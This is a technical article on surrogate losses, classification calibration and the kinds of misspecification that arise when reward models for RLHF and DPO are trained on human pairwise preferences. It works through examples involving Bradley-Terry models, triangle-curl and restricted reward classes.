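# Surrogate losses and classification calibration when reward models are misspecified

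## Reward models and the losses that stand in for ranking error

A reward model gives a single numerical score to a response, given its prompt. Developers of language models fit it to comparisons in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A good reward model should at least score the preferred response in each pair above the other. Gradient descent cannot minimize the number of pairs ranked incorrectly, so developers minimize a smoother function of the scores instead. Statisticians call this function a surrogate loss, and for reward models it is usually the logistic loss.

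Under the classical theory of surrogate losses, replacing ranking error with a surrogate loss is safe when training can reach the best possible predictor. That condition may well fail for a reward model, because its architecture is fixed, its size is finite, and its labels come from people who disagree with each other.

### From comparisons to scores

Learning a reward from comparisons predates its use on language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to answer. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded the pairs that contractors declined to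 compare.

For text, the standard early recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 heavily overlapping comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

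Some labellers also grade how strong their preference is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales with five or eight steps, but notes that developers have still reduced the grade to a binary label before training. The label shows only which of the two responses the labeller preferred, and both may be wrong. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second labeller might have chosen differently.

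Let x denote the prompt and y and y' the two responses. The preference probability η(x, y, y') is the probability that a labeller prefers y to y', so η = 0.5 means the labeller is equally likely to prefer either. The reward model r(x, y) is in practice a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. The score difference is r(x, y) − r(x, y'), which is positive when the model ranks y higher and negative when it ranks y' higher.

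Reward modelling then becomes binary classification, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. The input is the pair of responses, the label is +1 if the labeller chose y and −1 if the labeller chose y', and the prediction is the score difference. A general classifier could read both responses together and output any number, whereas a reward model scores each response separately and subtracts. The later training stage can therefore train the language model to raise a single score, but no reward model can reproduce cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

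The logistic loss comes from a statistical model of 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and supposes that i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = e^(r_i), and divide top and bottom by e^(r_i). The probability becomes

σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

A score difference of 0 then means even odds, a difference of 1 means the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

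To fit the scores, developers choose the reward model that makes the observed choices most probable. Let u be the score difference on a labelled pair, with the preferred response put first, so that a positive u means the model ranked the pair correctly. The model's probability for the observed choice is σ(u), and maximizing the product of these probabilities over the dataset is the same as minimizing the average of

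−log σ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so a score of 3.7 has no meaning by itself. The book therefore advises judging a reward model by checks such as its accuracy on held-out pairs, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

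The Bradley-Terry formula, adopted for convenience, implies that labellers almost never err when the gap in quality is large, but people err at some constant rate however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random. Under that assumption, the model never gives an observed choice a probability below 0.05, so the loss on a single comparison is at most −log 0.05, or about 3, whereas the plain logistic loss is unbounded.

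### The ranking error and its substitutes

Surrogate losses stand in for the 0-1 ranking loss, which is 1 if the model ranks a labelled pair the wrong way round and 0 otherwise. Its average over pairs is the ranking error. When the two scores are tied, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, treat the model as preferring the first response, while Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, count the tie as half an error.

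Even a perfect predictor has a positive ranking error when labellers disagree. If a labeller prefers the first response in a pair with probability η, the best prediction is the majority's choice, which is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). The average of this probability over all pairs is the minimum ranking error. The InstructGPT agreement rate of 72.6% gives a rough estimate of that minimum, because two labellers who choose independently agree on a pair with probability η² + (1 − η)². If labellers disagreed equally often on every pair, η would be about 0.84 or 0.16 on each, and the minimum would be about 16%. If they always agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the minimum would be about 27%. Other patterns of disagreement give values in between.

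Gradient descent cannot work on the 0-1 loss because the loss is flat almost everywhere. As a function of u, it is 1 for negative values and 0 from zero on, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. If a small change in the model's parameters improves a pair's u from −0.3 to −0.29, the pair is still wrong and the loss is still 1. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, makes the same point about any model that thresholds its output. The loss is also hard to minimize by other methods. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that minimizing it on a dataset is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the general case.

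So developers replace the step with a function that slopes. The four standard choices all depend on u alone:

| Loss | Formula | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0-1 | 1 if u < 0, 0 if u > 0 | 1 | by convention | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − u)² | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |

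The losses differ most in the left-hand column. For a pair misranked by a margin of 2, the logistic and hinge losses are about 3 times as large as for a tie, the exponential loss is 7 times as large and the squared loss 9 times. As the error grows, the exponential loss becomes the largest: at u = −5 it is 148, against 36 for the squared loss, 6 for the hinge and 5 for the logistic. The squared loss is lowest at u = 1 and then rises, as the right-hand side of the table shows, so a pair ranked correctly by a margin of 2 has the same loss as a tie.

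All four slope downward at u = 0, so gradient descent pushes an undecided pair in the right direction. The slope of the logistic loss is −0.88 at u = −2 and −0.12 at u = 2, so a clearly misranked pair gets about seven times as much weight in the gradient as a clearly correct one. All four are also convex: a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the average loss is also convex and has no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

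A low surrogate loss limits the rate of ranking mistakes because the hinge, squared and exponential losses are never lower than the 0-1 loss, and neither is the logistic loss when divided by log 2 (about 0.69). An average logistic loss of 0.07 therefore caps the ranking error at about 10%. But an average of 0.62, which might occur when labellers often disagree or the model fits badly, only caps it at 89%. That bound is almost useless, so a useful guarantee in such cases needs a different argument.

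Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), applies the same logistic loss without a separate reward model. It trains the policy π, that is, the language model itself, and takes β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, where π_ref is a fixed reference policy and the positive constant β sets how strongly training holds π to it. With y as the preferred response, the loss on a pair is

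−log σ( β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x)) ).

A positive score difference here means that the policy favours y over y' more than the reference does. The policy can still give y' the higher probability, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

Other losses in the table have similar counterparts. Tang and colleagues match the hinge loss to SLiC and the squared loss to IPO, and they found no existing method that used the exponential loss. The consequences of a loss's shape therefore apply to these methods as well as to explicit reward models.

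### Three sources of error

A trained reward model can rank badly for reasons that call for quite different remedies. Call the set of reward functions that the chosen architecture can represent the reward class. Let r_data be the function that training on a finite dataset produces. Let r_sur be the function in the class with the lowest expected surrogate loss over all the comparisons that labellers might make, and let r_rank be the function in the class with the lowest ranking error. Writing E for the ranking error of each, the excess of r_data over the floor splits exactly into three parts:

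E(r_data) − floor = [E(r_data) − E(r_sur)] + [E(r_sur) − E(r_rank)] + [E(r_rank) − floor].

Finite data accounts for the gap between r_data and r_sur. With few comparisons the training picks up accidents of the sample, and the usual cure is to collect more. (Imperfect optimization, where gradient descent stops short of the minimum, lands in the same bracket.)

The gap between r_rank and the floor comes from the limits of the reward class. If no function in the class ranks all the pairs as the majority of labellers would, changing the loss or adding data cannot close the gap. A larger network may close it, unless the preferences themselves are the obstacle. Wills and colleagues therefore divide the gap into a part that more capacity can remove and a part that it cannot.

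The remaining gap, between r_sur and r_rank, comes from the mismatch between the surrogate and the target. Both functions belong to the same class and are defined with unlimited data, so they differ only in what they minimize. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce this gap, and a developer who tracks only the surrogate loss will not see it, because r_sur has the lowest surrogate loss in the class.

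The mismatch disappears under realizability, the assumption that the reward class contains the function that is optimal among all functions. Wills and colleagues show that under the logistic loss, the optimal prediction on each pair is the log-odds of the preference, log(η / (1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η is above one half. So if some reward function in the class has score differences equal to the log-odds, minimizing the logistic loss finds it, and it ranks every pair as the majority does. A loss is classification-calibrated if its optimal prediction has the correct sign on every pair. But the classical results assume minimization over essentially all functions, and Mohri and Zhong point out that they give no guarantee for a restricted set, such as the networks of a given architecture.

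When the class lacks the ideal reward, minimizing the surrogate need not find the best ranking the class contains. Suppose there are three comparisons on which all labellers agree, and the class holds only two reward functions. Subtracting the rejected item's score from the preferred item's gives 0.5, 0.5 and −4 under the first function, which therefore ranks one pair wrongly, and −0.1, −0.1 and 3 under the second, which ranks two wrongly. The average logistic loss is 1.66 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so training selects the worse ranker. Letting training rescale the scores by any positive factor does not change this, because shrinking the first function's differences towards zero only lowers its loss towards 0.69. If the class also held a function that ranked all three pairs correctly, scaling that function up would drive its loss towards zero, and training would select it instead.

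## Classification calibration and the assumption it rests on

The classical guarantee starts from a single pair of responses and lets the model give that pair any score difference at all. Let a be the score difference and φ the surrogate loss. With probability η the labeller prefers y and the loss is φ(a). Otherwise the labeller prefers y' and the loss is φ(−a). The expected loss on the pair, or conditional surrogate risk, is therefore

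C(a) = η φ(a) + (1 − η) φ(−a).

For the logistic loss with η = 0.7, C falls until a = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, where the model's probability σ(a) equals 0.7, and then rises. Its minimum is 0.611 nats, using natural logarithms. If the model is not allowed to rank y above y', C is lowest at a tie, a = 0, where it equals log 2 ≈ 0.693. A wrong sign on this pair therefore gives a loss at least 0.082 nats above the minimum.

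Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, used that gap to define classification calibration. Let H(η) be the lowest value of C, and let H⁻(η) be its lowest value when a is zero or has the opposite sign to the majority's preference. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than one half. The definition excludes one half because there is no majority preference at that value.

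A simpler condition would require only that the exact minimizer of C have the right sign. *A note on margin-based loss functions in classification* (2004) calls this property Fisher consistency, meaning that the minimizer of the expected loss gives the Bayes-optimal rule, which here means choosing the response the majority prefers on every pair. But training only gets near a minimum, and that may not be enough. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, give an example with the hinge loss. Suppose a developer interprets a prediction as "y is better" only when a is at least 1. With η = 0.7, the exact minimizer is a = 1, which gives the correct answer. A prediction of 0.99 has almost the same expected loss (0.604 against 0.6) but gives the opposite answer. Moving the threshold to zero fixes this, because the expected loss of any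 wrong answer then exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount.

### A test at zero

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative.

This is enough because the derivative of C at zero is (2η − 1)φ'(0), which is negative when φ'(0) is negative and η is above one half. C therefore drops below C(0) just to the right of zero and, because it is convex, lies above C(0) everywhere to the left. The wrong answer with the smallest value of C is thus always a tie, so H⁻(η) = φ(0).

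Conversely, if the slope at zero is flat or positive, no positive a brings C below φ(0), so predicting the majority's preference is never better than predicting a tie. A kink at zero also breaks calibration. Bartlett and colleagues' example is the loss e^(−2a) for a ≤ 0 and e^(−a) for a > 0. When η = 0.6, raising a slightly above zero reduces the expected loss by 0.6 per unit from labellers who prefer y, but adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from those who prefer y'. Lowering a below zero adds 1.2 and subtracts 0.4. Both moves increase the expected loss, so the best prediction is a tie even though 60% of labellers prefer y. The same happens for any η between one third and two thirds. This loss is strictly convex, decreasing and never below the 0-1 loss, so even together those properties don't guarantee calibration.

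The logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses all pass the test, with slopes of −1/2, −1, −2 and −1 at zero. The hinge loss has a kink at 1, which doesn't affect its slope at zero. Convexity isn't necessary for calibration. Bartlett and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss, which is bounded and non-convex, is also calibrated.

### From excess loss to excess ranking error

Calibration also yields a number. Let θ = |2η − 1|, the majority's lead over the minority, which is 0.4 when η = 0.7. Ranking a pair against its majority raises the expected ranking error on that pair by exactly θ. It raises the expected surrogate loss by at least H⁻ − H, which for a convex calibrated loss is

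ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

Bartlett and colleagues call ψ the transform of the loss. The minimizers below also appear in Zhang's *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (2004), which proved an earlier inequality of the same kind.

| Loss | Best score difference | At η = 0.7 | ψ(θ) | Least cost of a wrong sign at η = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
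| Hinge | sign of 2η − 1 | 1 | θ | 0.4 |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.4 | θ² | 0.16 |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.42 | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.083 |
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.85 | ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] | 0.082 |

For any predictor f and any distribution of pairs, the main theorem then states that

ψ(excess ranking error of f) ≤ excess surrogate risk of f,

where both excesses are measured from the lowest value that any function can attain. The proof is short. The excess ranking error is the average, over all pairs, of θ on the pairs that f ranks against the majority and zero on the rest. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality says that ψ of this average is at most the average of ψ(θ) over the same wrongly ranked pairs, again counting the rest as zero. And on each of those pairs f pays at least ψ(θ) in excess surrogate loss, while on the others its excess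 is never negative.

The inequality is tight, in that for every θ some distribution and predictor come arbitrarily close to equality. It also suggests that the definition of calibration is the right one, because a loss is classification-calibrated if and only if, for every distribution, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the ranking error to its minimum. A training method whose ranking error converges to that minimum as its data grow is called Bayes-consistent.

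When labels are noisy, the theorem can give a much tighter bound than the fact that the scaled logistic loss lies above the 0-1 loss. For an average logistic loss of 0.62, that fact alone caps the ranking error at only 89%. Now suppose labellers split 70–30 on every pair. The lowest possible logistic loss is then 0.611, so the excess is 0.009, and the theorem puts the ranking error within 13.5 points of its 30% minimum, or at most about 44%. The bound can be tightened further here because no pair is close to even. Ranking a pair against the majority adds at least 0.082 to that pair's excess loss, so at most 11% of the pairs can be wrong, and the ranking error is at most about 34%. Zhang proves general bounds that improve in this way when few pairs are nearly even, as do Bartlett and colleagues.

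Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, make the same complaint about the cruder argument for the hinge loss, which relies only on the loss being an upper bound on the error rate. If η is the probability of one of the two classes, the lowest expected hinge loss is 2 min(η, 1 − η), twice the lowest error rate. With a 70–30 split, even the best possible predictor has an average hinge loss of 0.6, so the bound cannot guarantee an error rate below 60%.

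Developers do not know η, so they usually cannot compute the excess. The theorem is therefore more a reason to trust training than a way to certify a particular model. In the table, an excess of 0.01 guarantees a ranking error within 1 point of the floor for the hinge and only within 14 points for the logistic. This does not show that the hinge is the best loss, because training may reduce the two excesses at different rates. Bartlett and colleagues found that the curvature that weakens the transform can also make the surrogate risk converge faster as data accumulate.

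### Calibrated losses and calibrated probabilities

"Calibrated" has a second meaning in machine learning. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, among the pairs to which it assigns a 70% preference, labellers choose the favoured response 70% of the time. Classification calibration is a property of the loss and concerns only the sign of the reward difference between two responses.

The hinge loss can show which response labellers prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Its best score difference is 1 whether 55% or 95% of labellers prefer y. Zhang concludes that a support vector machine, a classifier trained with the hinge loss, gives no reliable information about its confidence when the labels are noisy. For the other three losses, the preference probability can be calculated from the best score difference a. It is σ(a) for the logistic loss, (1 + a)/2 for the squared loss and σ(2a)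 for the exponential loss. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, point out that the sigmoid and ramp losses, like the hinge, can give the right order but not the size of the reward.

These formulas hold when the loss is minimized over all functions. A reward model trained with the logistic loss may not reach that minimum, and its probabilities may be inaccurate even though it ranks most pairs correctly.

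### The same theory for preference pairs

Wills and colleagues applied this theory to DPO by treating the triple (x, y, y') as the input to a classifier. Their target is contextual preference accuracy, the probability that the sign of the prediction f(x, y, y') matches the labeller's choice, with half credit for ties. This equals one minus their version of the ranking error.

A DPO policy's score differences are relative to the reference policy. Wills and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not show that such a policy generates better text, because both responses may have lost probability to some third response.

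Fisher consistency follows directly from the log-odds formula in the table: every function that minimizes the expected logistic loss also maximizes contextual preference accuracy. Writing P for the accuracy, L for the expected logistic loss and a star for the best value over all functions, the quantitative version is

P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*).

The proof differs slightly from Bartlett and colleagues'. Let q = σ(f) be the predicted probability on one pair. The excess logistic loss on that pair is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities (η, 1 − η) and the predicted ones (q, 1 − q). By Pinsker's inequality, |η − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. If f has the wrong sign, then q and η lie on opposite sides of one half, so the lost accuracy, |2η − 1|, is at most 2|η − q|. Combining the two bounds and averaging over pairs gives the result. Zhang's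 analysis of logistic regression has the same constant, and Wills and colleagues present the inequality as standard.

Because of the square root, a tight guarantee requires a very small excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 nats guarantees an accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best, 0.005 nats guarantees one within 10 points, and 0.00005 nats guarantees one within 1 point.

### Where the pairs stop being separate

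All of these results define the best attainable risk over every measurable function of the input, which for practical purposes means every function. Bartlett and colleagues say so explicitly: they wanted to study the loss apart from the errors that a limited set of functions introduces. With that freedom a predictor can choose its answer on each pair without regard to any other pair, and so

lowest average surrogate risk = average of H(η) over pairs.

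A reward model cannot fit each pair independently. Its parameters are shared across pairs, so an update that lowers the loss on one comparison may raise it on another. The lowest risk in the reward class can then exceed the average of H(η), and the minimizer in the class need not have the right sign on any particular pair.

The inequality remains true for every function in the class, but it may no longer be useful. Zhang's version for a restricted class adds the approximation error, which is the lowest excess surrogate risk in the class, and no amount of data removes that term. The bound also measures excess risk relative to the minimum over all functions, so it does not compare the trained model with the best ranker in its own class. In the earlier example with two reward functions and three unanimous comparisons, training chose the function that ranked two pairs wrongly. That function has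 an excess logistic loss of 0.51, for which the theorem caps the ranking error at 91%. The theorem holds because the actual error is 67%, but the function that training rejected has an error of 33%.

Zhang's paper contains a starker case. A coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, and the class contains two models. The first gives heads a probability of 1, and the second gives it 0.1. Given enough tosses, maximum likelihood, which for a binary outcome means minimizing the logistic loss, almost surely picks the second model, because the first gives tails a probability of zero and a single tail makes its loss infinite. The second model predicts tails and is wrong 99.9% of the time, while the first would have been wrong 0.1% of the time.

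More capacity would fix both examples but not every case, because a reward model must also express each prediction as a difference of two scores. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) studies this restriction for AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Calibration is not sufficient there, even though the score can be any function. The hinge loss and the absolute loss |1 − a| are both calibrated, yet minimizing either can fail to give the best AUC.

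To see how the hinge loss fails, suppose three responses A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the three pairs are equally common.

| Pair | Labellers preferring the first | Best difference, hinge | Best difference, logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 60% | 1 | 0.41 |
| B and C | 67% | 1 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 75% | 1 | 1.10 |

Minimizing the hinge loss on each pair separately gives all three score differences the correct sign and a size of 1. But the difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so all three cannot be 1. The scores that minimize the total hinge loss are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, up to a shared constant, so the model ties A with B although 60% of labellers prefer A. Raising A's score slightly would reduce the expected loss on the A–B pair by 0.2 per unit but increase it on the A–C pair by 0.25. Lowering B's score slightly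 would give the same reduction but increase the loss on the B–C pair by 0.33. The correctly ordered scores 2, 1 and 0 have a total expected loss of 2.22, compared with 2.17 for the tie.

Nishimori and colleagues apply the pair-by-pair argument to score differences and conclude that minimizing any classification-calibrated loss preserves the order of the true rewards. The example above satisfies their assumptions but contradicts this conclusion for the hinge loss. The conclusion does hold for the sigmoid loss, one of the losses they propose. The expected sigmoid loss on every pair keeps falling as the correctly signed score difference grows, so scaling up a correctly ordered score moves the loss on all pairs towards its minimum at once. Calibration alone is also too weak to guarantee consistency for AUC, but *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves that a symmetric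 loss, one for which φ(a) + φ(−a) is constant, is AUC-consistent if it never increases and has a negative slope at zero.

The logistic loss also ranks the three responses correctly, because the score differences that minimize it for each pair are the log-odds, and 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10. The log-odds add up this way only because the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure departures from this model with a quantity called triangle-curl. If labellers preferred A to C 70% of the time instead of 75%, the best difference for that pair would be 0.85, and no three scores could match all the log-odds. Minimizing the logistic loss would then also mean fitting some pairs less closely in order to fit others better.

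## The ways a reward model can be misspecified

"Misspecification" can mean any of three problems. There may be no set of scores that reproduces the preferences. The right scores may exist, but the reward class may be too small to contain them. Or the labellers' choices may differ systematically from what the developer wants the model to learn, such as by habitually favouring the longer response. These problems need different remedies. A larger network helps when the class is too small, but it does nothing when no scores fit the preferences, and when the labels are skewed it may only reproduce the skew more faithfully.

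### Preferences that no scores can reproduce

Take three responses A, B and C to one prompt. Whatever scores a reward model gives them,

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Write f(y, y') for the log-odds of the preference, which is the best score difference under the logistic loss. A reward model can match all three log-odds only if they also sum to zero around the triangle. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl:

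curl(y₁, y₂, y₃) = f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

The converse also holds. If the curl is zero on every triangle, we can fix any response y₀ and define the score s(y) of each response as its log-odds against y₀. The triangle of y, y' and y₀ then gives f(y, y') = s(y) − s(y'), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The triangle-curl, I, measures how far preferences depart from this model. It is the average squared curl over many draws of a prompt and three independent responses to it. I is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, leaving aside pairs that never occur.

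The curl comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), which uses it to check whether ratings of films or web pages support a single ranking. The paper also shows that the triangle test can miss inconsistencies. Suppose labellers compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and prefer the first of each pair two times in three. The data contain no triangle, yet the log-odds around the loop sum to 4 log 2, so no scores fit. Checking triangles is enough when labellers compare every pair, but otherwise longer loops may need checking too.

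A dataset can also follow the Bradley-Terry model because of how it was built. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this happens whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong and a weak language model. A response's score is then the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the two sources. Such data have no curl, but the score only reflects which source a response probably came from.

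Wills and colleagues bound the cost of triangle-curl from both sides. Let s* be the score that gives each response its average log-odds against a random alternative, and let D be the smallest mean squared gap between the score differences in the reward class and those of s*. Then

δ²I/6 ≤ lowest excess logistic risk in the class ≤ D/8 + I/24.

The upper bound holds whenever the log-odds are finite and have a finite mean square. The lower bound also requires every true and predicted probability to lie between δ and 1 − δ. Both bounds come from the curvature of the logistic loss. The curvature is at most 1/4, so missing the log-odds by t raises the expected loss by at most t²/8. The differences of s* approximate the log-odds as closely as any scores can, with a mean squared error of I/3, and multiplying this by 1/8 gives the upper bound I/24. For the lower bound, the curvature is at least δ²,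 so the same step gives δ²I/6. With δ = 0.1 the two coefficients on I differ by a factor of 25, so the bounds are more useful for showing whether there is excess loss than for estimating its size.

A larger network can bring D close to zero, but it cannot change I, which depends only on the preferences and on how often each response occurs. At any size, the network's prediction for a pair is one score minus another, and these differences sum to zero around any triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that for networks with bounded scores, and preference probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, the lower bound holds at every network size. Avoiding this error requires a different kind of model, such as one that reads both responses together.

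### Wrong probabilities and wrong orders

Triangle-curl detects misspecified probabilities, but a developer may care only about the order. The probabilities are misspecified if no reward in the class has score differences equal to the log-odds. The order is misspecified if no reward in the class ranks every pair as the majority does. If the order is misspecified, the probabilities are too, but the converse doesn't hold.

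A cycle has both problems. Suppose a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds of each majority preference is log 2, so the three sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Any order must also contradict at least one majority. The order A, B, C contradicts the majority on A and C, and its ranking error over the three pairs is 44%, against a minimum of 33% for a predictor that can judge each pair separately. Jiang and colleagues stress that such cycles need not be noise. They can come from a group whose members disagree, or from one person who weighs several criteria.

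Suppose instead that labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 on each pair, and around the triangle they sum to 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41 rather than zero. These preferences therefore don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, which would require 69% of labellers to prefer A to C, given the first two preferences. Only the probabilities are misspecified, because the scores 2, 1 and 0 still put every pair in the majority's order and reach the minimum ranking error of 40%.

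Even when the reward class contains the right order, training may not find it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which the majority preference on every pair agrees with the order A, B, C, but the logistic loss ranks B first. In one version, labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the scores that minimize the logistic loss are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's large margin over C raises its score, and A's margins over B and C are too small to put A first.

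The table compares the three cases, drawing each response with equal probability.

| Preferences | Log-odds around A, B, C | Triangle-curl | Does a correct order exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B, B over C, C over A: all 67% | 2.08 | 0.96 | No |
| A over B, B over C, A over C: all 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | Yes |
| A over B 60%, B over C 88%, A over C 60% | 2.00 | 0.89 | Yes, but the logistic loss misses it |

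Xing's example has a correct order but almost as much triangle-curl as the cycle, so a large value does not rule out a correct order. The section on what a single score learns covers the general case of what the logistic fit converges to.

For the cycle, the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, by symmetry. The excess risk is then 0.038 nats, which lies between the lower bound of 0.018 (with δ close to one third) and the upper bound of 0.040.

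The departure is much smaller in real votes. Xing started with 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, and dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared size, against an average of 2.5% in data simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.008). The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, compared with 0.082 bits for the two-thirds cycle. Perhaps 0.0013 of those 0.0034 bits reflects a real misfit, and the rest is sampling noise.

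That is decent evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these votes, but not very wrong. The result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The test also scores whole language models, averaged over all prompts and voters, whereas a reward model scores individual responses to a given prompt. Averaging might create cycles that no single prompt has, or hide cycles that run in different directions on different prompts.

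### Reward classes that are too small

Sometimes the right scores exist but the reward model cannot represent them. They exist for the earlier three responses with Bradley-Terry strengths 3, 2 and 1, because the log-odds add up exactly. But if the reward model computes its score from features that are identical for A and C, it must give them the same score. Its best option is then to score B above both, which orders B and C correctly but A and B incorrectly. If the tie counts as half an error, the ranking error is 48%, against a minimum of 33%. Adding one feature that separates A from C would bring the error down to the minimum.

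DPO has its own version of this problem when the policy class cannot express the reward behind the preferences, which a later section covers.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, question whether richer features always help. They consider reward models that first turn a prompt and response into features φ and then compute a score from φ alone. Let p be the probability, averaged over all labellers, that y beats y'. Let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs of responses with the same features as y and y', and let Δr be the model's score difference. Then

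excess logistic risk = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ σ(Δr)),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two win probabilities. Dong and colleagues call the first average the embedding loss, since it measures what the features throw away. The second is the agreement cost, the misfit between the preferences visible through the features and the scores. The split is exact because σ(Δr) depends only on the features, so averaging p over pairs with the same features leaves the expected loss of any such reward unchanged.

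If the features are the same for every response, p_φ is one half everywhere, so a constant reward has no agreement cost and all the excess is embedding loss. If the features distinguish every response, the embedding loss is zero and any excess is agreement cost.

They claim that richer features shrink the embedding loss and enlarge the agreement cost, because a model that can tell more responses apart also has more cycles to fit. They conclude that an intermediate number of features can be best. Their opening example, the two-thirds cycle, illustrates this transfer from embedding loss to agreement cost well. With features that merge A and C, the averaged probabilities are all one half, so the best reward has an embedding loss of 0.038 nats and no agreement cost. With features that separate all three responses, the best reward has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.038 nats. But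 the total is the same, so the richer features do no harm in this example.

Suppose the features are nested, meaning that each richer set keeps all the distinctions of the poorer one. Any score computed from the poorer set can then also be computed from the richer one, so richer features cannot raise the total, which is the lowest attainable excess risk. Any increase in the agreement cost of the best reward is therefore at most the decrease in embedding loss.

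Adding features does not always increase the agreement cost. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with four responses scored 10, −10, 0 and 1, and the features group the first two together. The group then wins about half its comparisons with each of the other responses, while labellers prefer the response scored 1 to the one scored 0 in 73% of cases. No scores fit all three averages, so the agreement cost is positive. Adding a feature that separates the first two responses brings it to zero. Dong and colleagues prove a weaker result than their headline claim. They show that the embedding error cannot rise as nested features are added, and that a lower bound on the agreement cost cannot fall. They acknowledge that the frequency of cycles may not rise with the bound.

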